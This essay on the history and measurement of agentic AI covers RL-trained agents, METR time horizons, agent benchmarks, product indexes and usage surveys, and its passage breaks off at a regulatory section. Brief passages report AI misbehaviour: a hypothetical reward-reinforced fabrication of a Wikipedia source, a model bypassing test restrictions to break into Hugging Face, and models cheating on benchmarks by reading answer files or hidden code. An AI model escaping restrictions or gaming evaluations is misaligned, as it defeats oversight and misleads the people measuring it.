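GPT-4 had been trained to continue text and to give answers that people liked, but not specifically to finish tasks such as a market report in AutoGPT's loop. Developers later trained models on whole tasks using reinforcement learning, which had also been used to train AlphaGo.

OpenAI had tried reinforcement learning with WebGPT. After each browsing session, a second model predicted how much people would like the answer, and the score served as the reward. Judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the version trained only on human examples 58% of the time. A simpler method raised that figure to 68%. It had the version trained on examples write 64 answers, then picked the one with the highest predicted score. Adding reinforcement learning to this method brought little further benefit, so Nakano and colleagues left it out of their main tests.

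The method became more useful with tasks whose results a computer can check. In programming, the model typically receives a faulty program and tries to fix it many times, each time reading files, changing code and running tests in a harness. An attempt earns a reward if the final program passes the tests. Training then makes the choices in successful attempts more likely, so developers don't have to judge individual choices, such as whether to read a certain file. OpenAI said that it trained the model behind Codex, its 2025 coding agent, this way on real programming tasks, so that the model could keep running tests until they passed.

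Training by trial and reward addresses AutoGPT's weaknesses, because a model sometimes gets a reward when it notices a failed search and tries something else, but never when it repeats the same search forever. Yao and colleagues had earlier trained smaller models on 3,000 successful runs of ReAct, and the smallest then beat a model almost eight times its size that had only been given examples in its prompt. Their models imitated good runs rather than learning by trial and reward, but the result suggested that models could learn to work in a loop.

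It's hard to tell how much of the later improvement came from reinforcement learning, because models, tools and harnesses all improved in the same years. When Anthropic built a coding agent, it spent more time on the tools than on the main prompt. The model kept making mistakes when it gave file locations relative to its current folder. Anthropic changed the tool to require full locations, and the mistakes stopped without any retraining.

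Nakano and colleagues warned in 2021 that rewarding only the result can also be dangerous. If WebGPT had been able to fill in forms, it could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer. If it had happened to do this during training, the reward would probably have reinforced the behaviour. They considered the risk from WebGPT very low because it could only search and follow existing links, but argued that developers should need stronger proof of safety before giving more capable models web access, even in training. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had bypassed its restrictions during a cybersecurity test, reached the public internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

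### Long jobs and teams of agents

An agent's history grows with every pass, but a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. On a long job, the earliest part of the history, including the plan, may no longer fit. In Anthropic's 2025 research system, the team of search agents that Willison describes, the lead agent therefore saves its plan to a separate memory before it starts. The software cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read.

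The lead agent's three to five subagents each have their own history and return only their most important findings, so the lead agent doesn't have to read all the pages they read. Running the subagents in parallel, with each using several tools at once, cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

Early versions wasted a lot of effort, for example by starting fifty subagents for a simple question, searching endlessly for sources that didn't exist, or letting agents distract each other with constant updates. Anthropic improved them mainly by rewriting their instructions. The lead agent now has to give each subagent an objective, a format for its answer, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task. Anthropic also had an agent try out faulty tools dozens of times and rewrite their descriptions, after which other agents finished their tasks in 40% less time. Human testers caught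 problems that automatic checks had missed, such as agents choosing low-quality websites that ranked well in searches instead of academic papers.

Developers also supervise coding agents less closely than before. A developer can give a task to what Willison calls an asynchronous coding agent, do something else and later receive a set of proposed changes. Darous describes OpenAI's Codex app, announced in February 2026, as a way to direct several such agents at once. By late 2026, agents on long jobs commonly save notes and plans outside the model's history, run tests along the way and hand parts of the work to subagents, each of which still runs the basic loop.

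### What is new and what is inherited

Much of this resembles how classical agents worked. Shakey and the belief–desire–intention agents also acted and checked for changes in a cycle. The harness setting that controls whether an agent may send an email without asking serves the same purpose as the confidence levels in Maes's 1994 email agent.

The biggest change is that people have to spell out less. Shakey could take only requests about rooms and boxes, whereas a language-model agent can start from almost any request, including a vague one. Programmers also no longer have to specify the conditions and effects of every action, as they did for Shakey and the Internet Softbot. Instead, they describe each tool in ordinary prose, which Anthropic recommends writing as if for a junior developer, with examples and unusual cases. One agent can therefore handle a wide range of tasks with a lot of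 freedom in how it does them, a combination earlier systems lacked.

In exchange, developers gave up a guarantee that STRIPS had provided. Before Shakey moved, it had a finished plan that was certain to reach the goal, at least on paper, if its map and descriptions of actions were correct. A language model's next tool call is a likely continuation of the history, and nothing guarantees that the whole series will work. Programmers can partly make up for this by testing the code, which is one reason Anthropic gives for calling coding a particularly promising use of agents. A traveller whose agent emails a hotel about a late arrival has no such test, and finds out only on getting there whether the email worked.

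## What controlled tests show about working unaided

WebGPT ran tools in a loop in 2021 and AutoGPT took on whole projects in 2023, but an agent built to attempt a job may still fail at it. To find out what agents can finish, researchers give them tasks with checkable results, let them work unaided and score what they produce. These tests suggest that systems able to finish substantial work without help arrived in 2025 or 2026, some years after systems designed to attempt it. The exact date depends on how long the work has to be and how often the agent has to succeed.

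### Why length matters

Small risks of error add up over a long job, as with AutoGPT's market report. If each step has the same independent chance *p* of being right, the chance that all *n* steps are right is *pⁿ*.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | Under 1% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has an even chance of finishing a job of 13 or 14 steps. At 99%, it has an even chance of finishing a job of 69 steps. Someone who asks the model single questions may barely notice this improvement, but it lets the model finish jobs about five times as long with the same odds.

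This rule does not apply to an agent that can correct its errors. If it gets 5% of steps wrong but notices and fixes four out of five of those mistakes, only 1% of steps stay wrong, and its chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%.

### Asking once and asking in a loop

Andrew Ng drew attention to this effect early on, in a letter published on 20 March 2024 in his company's newsletter, The Batch (2024). He compared models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises that OpenAI had published in 2021. Each exercise describes a function, and the model's code passes if it gives the right outputs. *Agentic Design Patterns Part 1* (Ng, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% when asked once and the newer GPT-4 solved 67.0%. In an agent loop, where a model can check and revise its work, GPT-3.5 solved up to 95.1%, more than GPT-4 solved without a loop.

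Ng's team took these figures from several research groups, and 95.1% was the best result with a loop. HumanEval is also a poor test of substantial work, because a programmer can write most of the functions in a few minutes. The comparison is good evidence that loops help, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent could complete a day's work unaided.

A later experiment used harder problems and kept the model the same. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 repair faults in real software. It fixed about 1.3% of them when it received some relevant files and answered once. This rose to 12.5%, still only one in eight, when it could repeatedly search, edit and run the code.

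### The first agent benchmarks

Three of the best-known tests for agents appeared within a few months of AutoGPT. WebArena (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a discussion forum and a site for managing code. Software checks whether each task has been done, such as whether the right post now exists on the forum. GAIA (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) has 466 questions with short, definite answers. Finding them takes some searching, reading files and calculating. SWE-bench (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) has 2,294 problems that users had reported in popular Python programs. The model has to change the code so that the project's own tests pass.

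| Test | Best model in 2023 | Humans | A later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 14% | 78% | 58% (OpenAI's Operator, January 2025) |
| GAIA | 15% | 92% | 67% (OpenAI's deep research, February 2025) |
| SWE-bench | 2% | No score, since people had already fixed every problem | About 75% (August 2025, on a checked selection of 500 problems) |

The last of these figures comes from a comment on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread about new test results.

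Even some of the low scores of 2023 were achieved with help. GPT-4 scored 15% on GAIA using plugins that a person had picked for each question. On SWE-bench, a search program chose files for the models to read, and the models then answered once instead of working in a loop.

By 2026 all three tests had become unreliable for judging the best systems. That April, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that a program could score close to 100% on WebArena, GAIA and the 500 checked SWE-bench problems without doing the tasks. On WebArena, for example, it could open a file of answers stored on the test machine. OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on the 500 SWE-bench problems two months earlier, because some had faulty tests and some of the solutions had appeared in models' training data.

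Even without cheating, an agent can pass SWE-bench with code that a project's maintainers would reject. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the solutions that had passed, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. An agent has not really finished the job unaided if its work needs that much correction.

### How METR measures a time horizon

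In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed a measure of how big a job an agent can do, which a percentage score on a benchmark doesn't indicate. The measure, called the time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent completes at a stated success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tests made up mostly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. Each task is self-contained and has a result that a program can check. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts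 as two hours long.

Each model works in a harness and gets six separate runs at every task, up to a limit on time and on the amount of text it processes. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

```
probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(-b × (log2 h - log2 t)))
```

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *b* is the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half.

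In August 2025, for example, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo reported. A curve through those two points predicts success on about 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

These figures also show that the rule of independent steps is too simple. If GPT-5 had run the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would have been about 44 minutes, not 25. One reason is that failures cluster on particular tasks. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

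### From fifty minutes to a working week

METR's first results, in March 2025, gave a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models. The horizon for GPT-2, from 2019, was two seconds. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

The time horizon grew faster after that. OpenAI's o3 reached an hour and a half in April 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 50 minutes by the end of the year. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers behind the method, sets out to explain the latter figure. In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

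Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the model could already do nearly all of the test's tasks. In January she had predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with only a 20% chance that it would be more than about 40.

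Cheating also became a problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes found ways to see the answers. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected result. METR counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success would raise the estimate above 270 hours. The large gap suggests that the model cheated on many of the longest tasks, where a few extra successes raise the estimate substantially.

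On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new assessment with longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports, citing the technology publication The Information, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That puts GPT-6 Astra at about the upper end of Cotra's range. The horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

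### How far to trust the numbers

METR uses a time horizon to measure the difficulty of tasks, but people often misread it as the length of time an agent can be left running. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, according to METR. A horizon of eight hours also doesn't mean that a model can do any job for a day. METR's professionals come to each task without knowing the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or an outside contractor could do in two hours. Somebody who knew the code well might need much less time.

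The human timings are especially weak for long tasks. METR uses experts' estimates where it has no reliable timing, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November collection are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the earlier results to allow for uncertainty in those times. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. METR's figures are therefore better evidence for how fast agents are improving than for what any one agent can do.

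Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped the assumption that task difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. On METR's 228 tasks, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much of the apparent progress before 2025 was in the easier range, below 30 minutes.

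### Freelance projects and matters of judgement

Most paid work is less tidy than METR's tasks, and no program can check it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as animated advertisements, architectural plans and small video games. The freelancers took a median of 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

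The best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Many of the failures were basic, including damaged files and videos that ended far too soon. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% when set to high effort. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all types of paid work, so a long horizon in programming is a poor guide to how well an agent will do other work.

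The Remote Labor Index still tests agents under fairly favorable conditions, because its projects come with a complete brief and exclude work that depends on talking to the client. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None, including the two top models named in the title, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

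METR found a similar weakness in its November assessment. It asked models to design tests of AI for its own research, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at such work, however. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on test design, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

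Reinforcement learning may explain part of this difference, because it is hard to reward a good choice of research topic when nobody will know for a year whether it was good. Many benchmarks have a similar bias, because their designers prefer tasks that software can grade.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, considers the resulting error enormous. He compared horizons based on METR's chart with records of the tasks that OpenAI and Google staff give their companies' models. At 80% success, the chart-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact multiples are uncertain because Naam inferred the chart-based figures from the models' scores on other benchmarks. The direction of the gap agrees with METR's own findings that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole.

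### Choosing a threshold chooses a date

These results make it possible to date agentic AI by how much work it can finish, provided the required amount is specified. The table uses METR's 50% horizons. METR also charts 80% horizons, but the table's two dates at that level are rough estimates calculated from the 50% figures, based on the assumption that the 50% horizon is always about five and a half times the 80% horizon, as it was for GPT-5. A model would then need a 50% horizon of about 44 hours to finish a day's work four times out of five.

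| What the agent has to finish unaided | When a system first could |
|---|---|
| One minute of software work, half the time | March 2023, with GPT-4 |
| One hour of software work, half the time | April 2025, with o3 |
| One hour of software work, 80% of the time | Around the end of 2025 (estimate) |
| One day of software work, half the time | February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6 |
| One working week of software work, half the time | By November 2026, with GPT-6 Astra |
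| One day of software work, 80% of the time | Late 2026 or after (estimate) |

The dates for day-long tasks are especially uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, so the first model to complete such tasks half the time may have come somewhat later.

The row for one hour at 50% fits the common view that agents arrived in 2025. GPT-4, in the first row, failed about half the time on software tasks of a few minutes, which helps explain the reputation of AutoGPT, a program that gave it whole projects. If "agentic AI" means only systems that can take on a day's work and usually get it right, it is only now appearing, even for software.

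No threshold is more correct than the others, and the choice of task matters as much as the choice of length. Shakey and Remote Agent could not have started on METR's tasks, so the table omits them. But in 1999 Remote Agent would have passed a test of planning a spacecraft's engine use and navigation pictures, which a 2022 chatbot would have failed. Time horizons show when systems became able to do a certain kind of professional work, mostly on computers, so they don't refute the earlier dates for agents in general.

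### The missing supervisor

Tests also fix the level of supervision in advance, whereas users choose it for themselves. During one of METR's runs, nobody approves the agent's steps, answers its questions or takes over. This makes the results comparable, but a time horizon therefore does not measure how much freedom people give an agent in practice. A developer may let a weaker agent work all night and make a stronger one ask before every command.

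Testing an agent without a supervisor can make it look worse than it is in practice. An agent that misunderstands an instruction early on fails the whole task, even if asking its user one question would have corrected the mistake. At the levels where Feng and colleagues call the user a collaborator or consultant, the user would probably have noticed the mistake.

Controlled tests can also make an agent look better than it would in ordinary use, because mistakes in them do no real harm. METR prepares the environment, chooses a suitable harness and restarts runs when the equipment breaks. If the agent deletes the wrong file, it fails that attempt, but nobody loses any work. A 50% success rate may be acceptable to a programmer who can test the code in a few seconds. The same rate might save no time for a traveller who has to check each flight, date and hotel booking by hand. It would also be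 sensible for the traveller to keep the setting that makes the agent ask before paying.

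## Products, usage records and surveys

Unlike controlled tests, product documents can show how much freedom companies allow their agents, and usage logs can show how much people actually give them. Surveys cover far more workplaces than either, but their results depend heavily on how the question defined an agent.

### How the AI Agent Index chose its thirty products

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates that language models had found by searching the web. They kept only products that met all four of their requirements for agency:

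- Autonomy: the product does most of a task independently, though it may still rely on its user for critical decisions.
- Goal complexity: it accepts a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions, and can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own.
- Environmental interaction: it chooses its own tools and has write access to a computer, so it can change things as well as read them.
- Generality: it copes with vague instructions and adapts to new tasks.

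A threshold of three tool calls is easy to meet. The agent that warned the Lisbon hotel about a late arrival made four, and its email changed something outside the conversation. WebGPT, OpenAI's 2021 browsing system, often made many more, but it could only read web pages, so it would not have met the requirement for write access.

Each product also needed some sign of importance, which could be at least 10,000 web searches, at least 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or a developer that was worth a billion dollars, belonged to certain industry groups or had signed certain safety commitments. Finally, it had to be publicly available, usable without software engineering skills and suitable for general tasks. Thirty products remained: twelve chat applications with tools, five agents that operate a browser or a whole device, and thirteen platforms on which businesses build agents for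 their own work.

### What the criteria do to the date

Staufer and colleagues date 24 of the 30 products to 2024–25, but some of these are older products that gained major agentic features in those years. ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, both date from 2022 but became agentic later. A new product can also have two dates, as with Claude Code, which Anthropic first released in February 2025 and made generally available that May.

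The criteria would exclude most earlier systems, for various reasons:

| System | Requirement it would fail |
|---|---|
| Remote Agent, 1999 | General tasks and public availability |
| Siri, 2011 | Goal complexity, since programmers had set up its sequences of actions |
| WebGPT, 2021 | Write access and public availability |
| ChatGPT at its launch, 2022 | Tool use of any kind |
| GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant | General tasks, because it only helps with code |

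AutoGPT was among the 95 candidates but not the final 30, probably because it was unreliable or required some technical skill to run. The search figures also covered only 2025, which would count against a program whose popularity peaked in 2023.

These rules are sensible for a catalogue of widely used products, but the 2024–25 date they produce is only when general-purpose agents that people could use without programming came onto the market. The first Index, which covered 2024, had broader criteria and included agents built by academic research groups, so differences in product counts between the two editions would partly reflect the change in rules.

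### How much freedom the products allow

Staufer and colleagues rated each product on the five-level scale of Feng and colleagues, on which the user directs everything at level 1 and only observes at level 5. Many products cover several levels. Claude Code, for example, ranges from 1 to 4 because its user can discuss a plan with it or switch on automatic approval.

The chat assistants generally had the least autonomy, at levels 1 to 3. They carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message. Browser agents reached levels 4 and 5. Perplexity's browser, Comet, proceeds without asking after receiving a request, whereas ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as checkout. A traveller booking the Lisbon flight would therefore have a last chance to notice a wrong date with ChatGPT Agent, but perhaps not with Comet.

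Business platforms have separate ratings for building an agent and for running it. The building stage is rated at levels 1 to 3 because the employee makes most of the decisions. The finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, and an incoming email or a database change can start it with nobody present. On HubSpot's platform, for example, actions require approval by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval.

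Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products. Four others had no documented way, even though they act autonomously. Some business platforms let customers stop all their agents at once but not individually.

Staufer and colleagues based these ratings on public documents and demonstrations and did not run their own tests. They asked the developers for corrections, but only four made substantive comments. A level 5 rating therefore indicates that a product can run unattended, but not how many customers use it that way.

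### How long people leave Claude Code alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the best public evidence of what users let agents do. The company examined records from Claude Code and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its API, the service that lets other companies build software on its models. It defined an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, which is broader than the Index's definition.

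Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by its user. The median was about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to about 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose gradually, without jumping when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust and more ambitious projects also contributed.

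The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. Anthropic suspects that the new users and the return from holiday hobby projects to ordinary work help explain the drop. Turn length can therefore fall even if the agent is no less capable. It can also fall because a faster model does the same work in less time.

People can use an agent for many hours a week even when each turn is short. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. Much of that time may consist of short bursts of work with a person reading, answering and correcting in between.

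Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares the 99.9th percentile of turn length, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But it warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's measures a person's working time, not the agent's.

Records from Anthropic's staff support the argument better. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, the users work for the company that makes the tool, and Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded.

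### Approving less and interrupting more

Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic suggests that beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions).

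This fits the figures, but the pattern may have other causes. Anthropic included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been comfortable with automatic approval from the start, or may give the agent harder work that needs more correction.

Claude Code also limits its own independence by stopping to ask for clarification. It did this more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of the cases when it stopped itself, it offered the user a choice between approaches. Some of these questions may have been unnecessary, and Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

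The wider sample of tool calls suggests that most agents had some supervision. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. About 8,000 calls, or 0.8% of the sample, seemed irreversible. A person appeared to be involved in 67% of calls for complex goals, compared with 87% for the simplest ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

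These shares are rough estimates. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, which makes the 73% too high. On the other hand, a customer might review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Some of the apparently dangerous actions were probably security tests. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where people can check results by running the code, so the figures may not apply to law or medicine. They also cover only one company's models.

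### OpenAI's record of its own agents

OpenAI has published a more direct estimate of how often agents finish work unaided, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 18 November. It concerns research tasks that the company's staff gave to coding agents, grouped by how long a person would need for them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

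| Time a person would need | Completed without human intervention, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents also did better at some kinds of work than others, succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Whether an employee thought that unsupervised agents had arrived would reasonably depend on which of these tasks they mostly did.

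These tasks were real work, unlike METR's tests, which is a great advantage. But the staff chose which tasks to give the agents, and their choices probably changed as the agents improved. The doubling understates the progress if staff gave the agents harder work in October than in March, and overstates it if they had learned to avoid tasks at which agents fail.

In an earlier report under the same title, published on 6 September, OpenAI said that success rates generally rose from January to July, but that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. Counting all of these successes would therefore give more than twice as many as counting only the unaided ones. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

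According to the September report, OpenAI's agents worked fewer total hours than its research staff until June 2026. By mid-August they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, partly because many researchers ran several agents at once. At that ratio, nobody could watch every agent all the time. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, likewise reports OpenAI's view that humans are "still central" to AI development.

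### What surveys count as using an agent

Few organisations publish such logs, so most claims about how widely people use agents rest on surveys. The best-known result comes from the consulting firm McKinsey. *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. The survey ran from 25 June to 29 July 2025 and covered 1,993 individuals, who answered on their organisations' behalf. Staufer and colleagues incorrectly describe it as a survey of 1,993 companies.

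The 62% consists of 39% whose organisations had begun experimenting with agents and 23% whose organisations were "scaling" them, which means expanding their use in at least one business function. No more than 10% of respondents reported scaling agents in any single function, such as human resources or IT. Michael Chui, who co-wrote the report, concluded that agent use was not yet widespread.

McKinsey described agents as systems that are based on foundation models and can act in the real world, planning and carrying out several steps. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, including language models. McKinsey's description excludes thermostats and Shakey, but it doesn't require agents to work unsupervised. If three engineers at a company with 10,000 employees try out a coding agent and check every line it writes, the company is experimenting with agents.

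The following year's survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), questioned 1,719 people in May and June. Among organisations with annual revenue of at least a billion dollars, the share scaling agents rose from 27% to 40%, while the share at least experimenting barely changed, from 70% to 73%. Many large organisations had thus moved on from trials, a change that shows up only when surveys count trials and regular use separately. Smaller organisations barely changed on either measure, with scaling flat at about 22%.

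In IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of all respondents in 2026 reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 3% in manufacturing. "Scaling" doesn't mean that agents have taken over a department, and it doesn't indicate how closely anyone supervises them.

The MIT and Boston Consulting Group report that Newsday quoted found that, in 2025, 35% of organisations had adopted agentic AI and another 44% planned to. The 35% falls between McKinsey's 23% for scaling and 62% for at least experimenting, as one would expect if some respondents counted a serious trial as adoption and others didn't. McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group both advise companies on adopting AI, so they benefit if executives feel that their competitors are ahead.

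Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received over 49,000 responses to its 2025 survey, according to its July announcement (Stack Overflow, 2025), but only 31,877 people answered the question about agents. The question, as printed in the results (Stack Overflow, 2025), defined agents as "autonomous software entities" that can operate with "minimal to no direct human ...". About 31% said they used agents at work, including 14% who used them daily. Another 14% used AI only as a copilot or to complete their code, and 38% had no plans to use agents.

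This definition is much stricter about supervision than McKinsey's, but respondents may not have applied it strictly. In a follow-up question about ready-made "agents, copilots or assistants", 82% of those who answered had used ChatGPT and 68% had used GitHub Copilot. Both had agentic features by then, but many people also used them just for answers or suggestions. Only about 5% had used AutoGPT, which fits the definition better than the simplest form of either product.

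Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reported that the share using agents at work had risen to 59% by late April 2026. That survey had only 1,100 respondents, so the increase may partly reflect who answered. In the same survey, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. If that 63% is a share of agent users, about 22% of all respondents let agents run this way more than rarely. Most respondents (60%) also blocked agents from making unapproved changes to systems.

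In the same survey, 68% preferred a single agent to a more complex arrangement of several. The OECD generally reserves "agentic AI" for co-ordinated agents, and by that definition most of these people were not using agentic AI.

### Agent washing

Some of the products behind these survey answers may be chatbots or older automation sold as agents, a practice called "agent washing". For example, a company might take a customer-service chatbot that answers questions from a fixed list and rename it an "AI service agent" without changing anything else. A customer who then reported using agents in a survey would be answering honestly, but the answer would be wrong under most definitions.

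In June 2025, Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agentic AI really did. It also predicted that customers would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or poor control of risks. Gartner sells advice to companies choosing technology, and they have more reason to pay for it if many sellers make false claims. Eight months earlier, it had promoted agentic AI as the top technology trend for 2025.

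The estimate of 130 is hard to check without the names of the companies and the test Gartner applied. The AI Agent Index gives more detail about its criteria, but it covers only the thirty most prominent products, so we can't use it to work out how many genuine agents exist. One directory that Staufer and colleagues consulted lists over 600 products as agentic.

Any such number also depends on how one defines an agent. Many of the Index's business platforms let customers arrange steps on a screen and put a language model in some of them. The result may be what Anthropic calls a workflow, because a person fixed the path in advance. Ng would still call it agentic to some degree. A seller who describes it as an agent might therefore be agent washing under Anthropic's definition but not under Ng's.

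Agent washing leads people to overestimate how common agents are and how early they appeared. Surveys can also undercount agents, because an employee may not know that the software sorting his company's invoices overnight is an agent, and would report that he doesn't use one. Logs partly avoid both problems because a tool call leaves a record whatever the product is called, but they don't cover what happened outside the company that keeps them.

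### From trying an agent to leaving it alone

One way to compare these records is to ask when each measure passed one half.

| What one counts | Latest figure | When it passed one half |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations at least experimenting with agents (Singla and colleagues) | 62%, mid-2025 | By mid-2025 |
| People who use agents at work at all (Stack Overflow) | 59%, April 2026 | Between mid-2025 and April 2026 |
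| Large organisations scaling agents in at least one function (Tinkoff and colleagues) | 40%, mid-2026 | Not by June 2026 |
| People who let agents run entirely on autopilot more than rarely (Stack Overflow) | At most 37%, April 2026 | Not by April 2026 |
| Two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents finish unaided (EconoTimes) | 46%, October 2026 | Not by October 2026 |

The rows count different things, so the differences between their figures are not meaningful. A threshold of one half is also arbitrary, and it marks when a practice became widespread rather than when it first appeared. In 1999, for example, Remote Agent ran a spacecraft without anyone approving its plans, at a time when almost no organisation was experimenting with anything similar.

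The gap between the first row and the later ones is still informative, because supervision often continues after the trial ends. Suppose an insurer has an agent draft decisions on ten old claims while a clerk checks each one. The insurer belongs in the first row from that day, but it begins to run work without supervision only when the clerk stops checking. That may happen years later or never, even if the agent does not change.

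## Regulators' definitions and the assessment of autonomy risks

Definitions of agentic AI matter to regulators because they can determine which systems get extra scrutiny. Official definitions differ almost as much as researchers' do, and the EU's main AI law, the AI Act, doesn't define the term. But an insurer that stops checking its AI agent's decisions on claims is still responsible for them, whatever it calls the software.

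### What the official texts require

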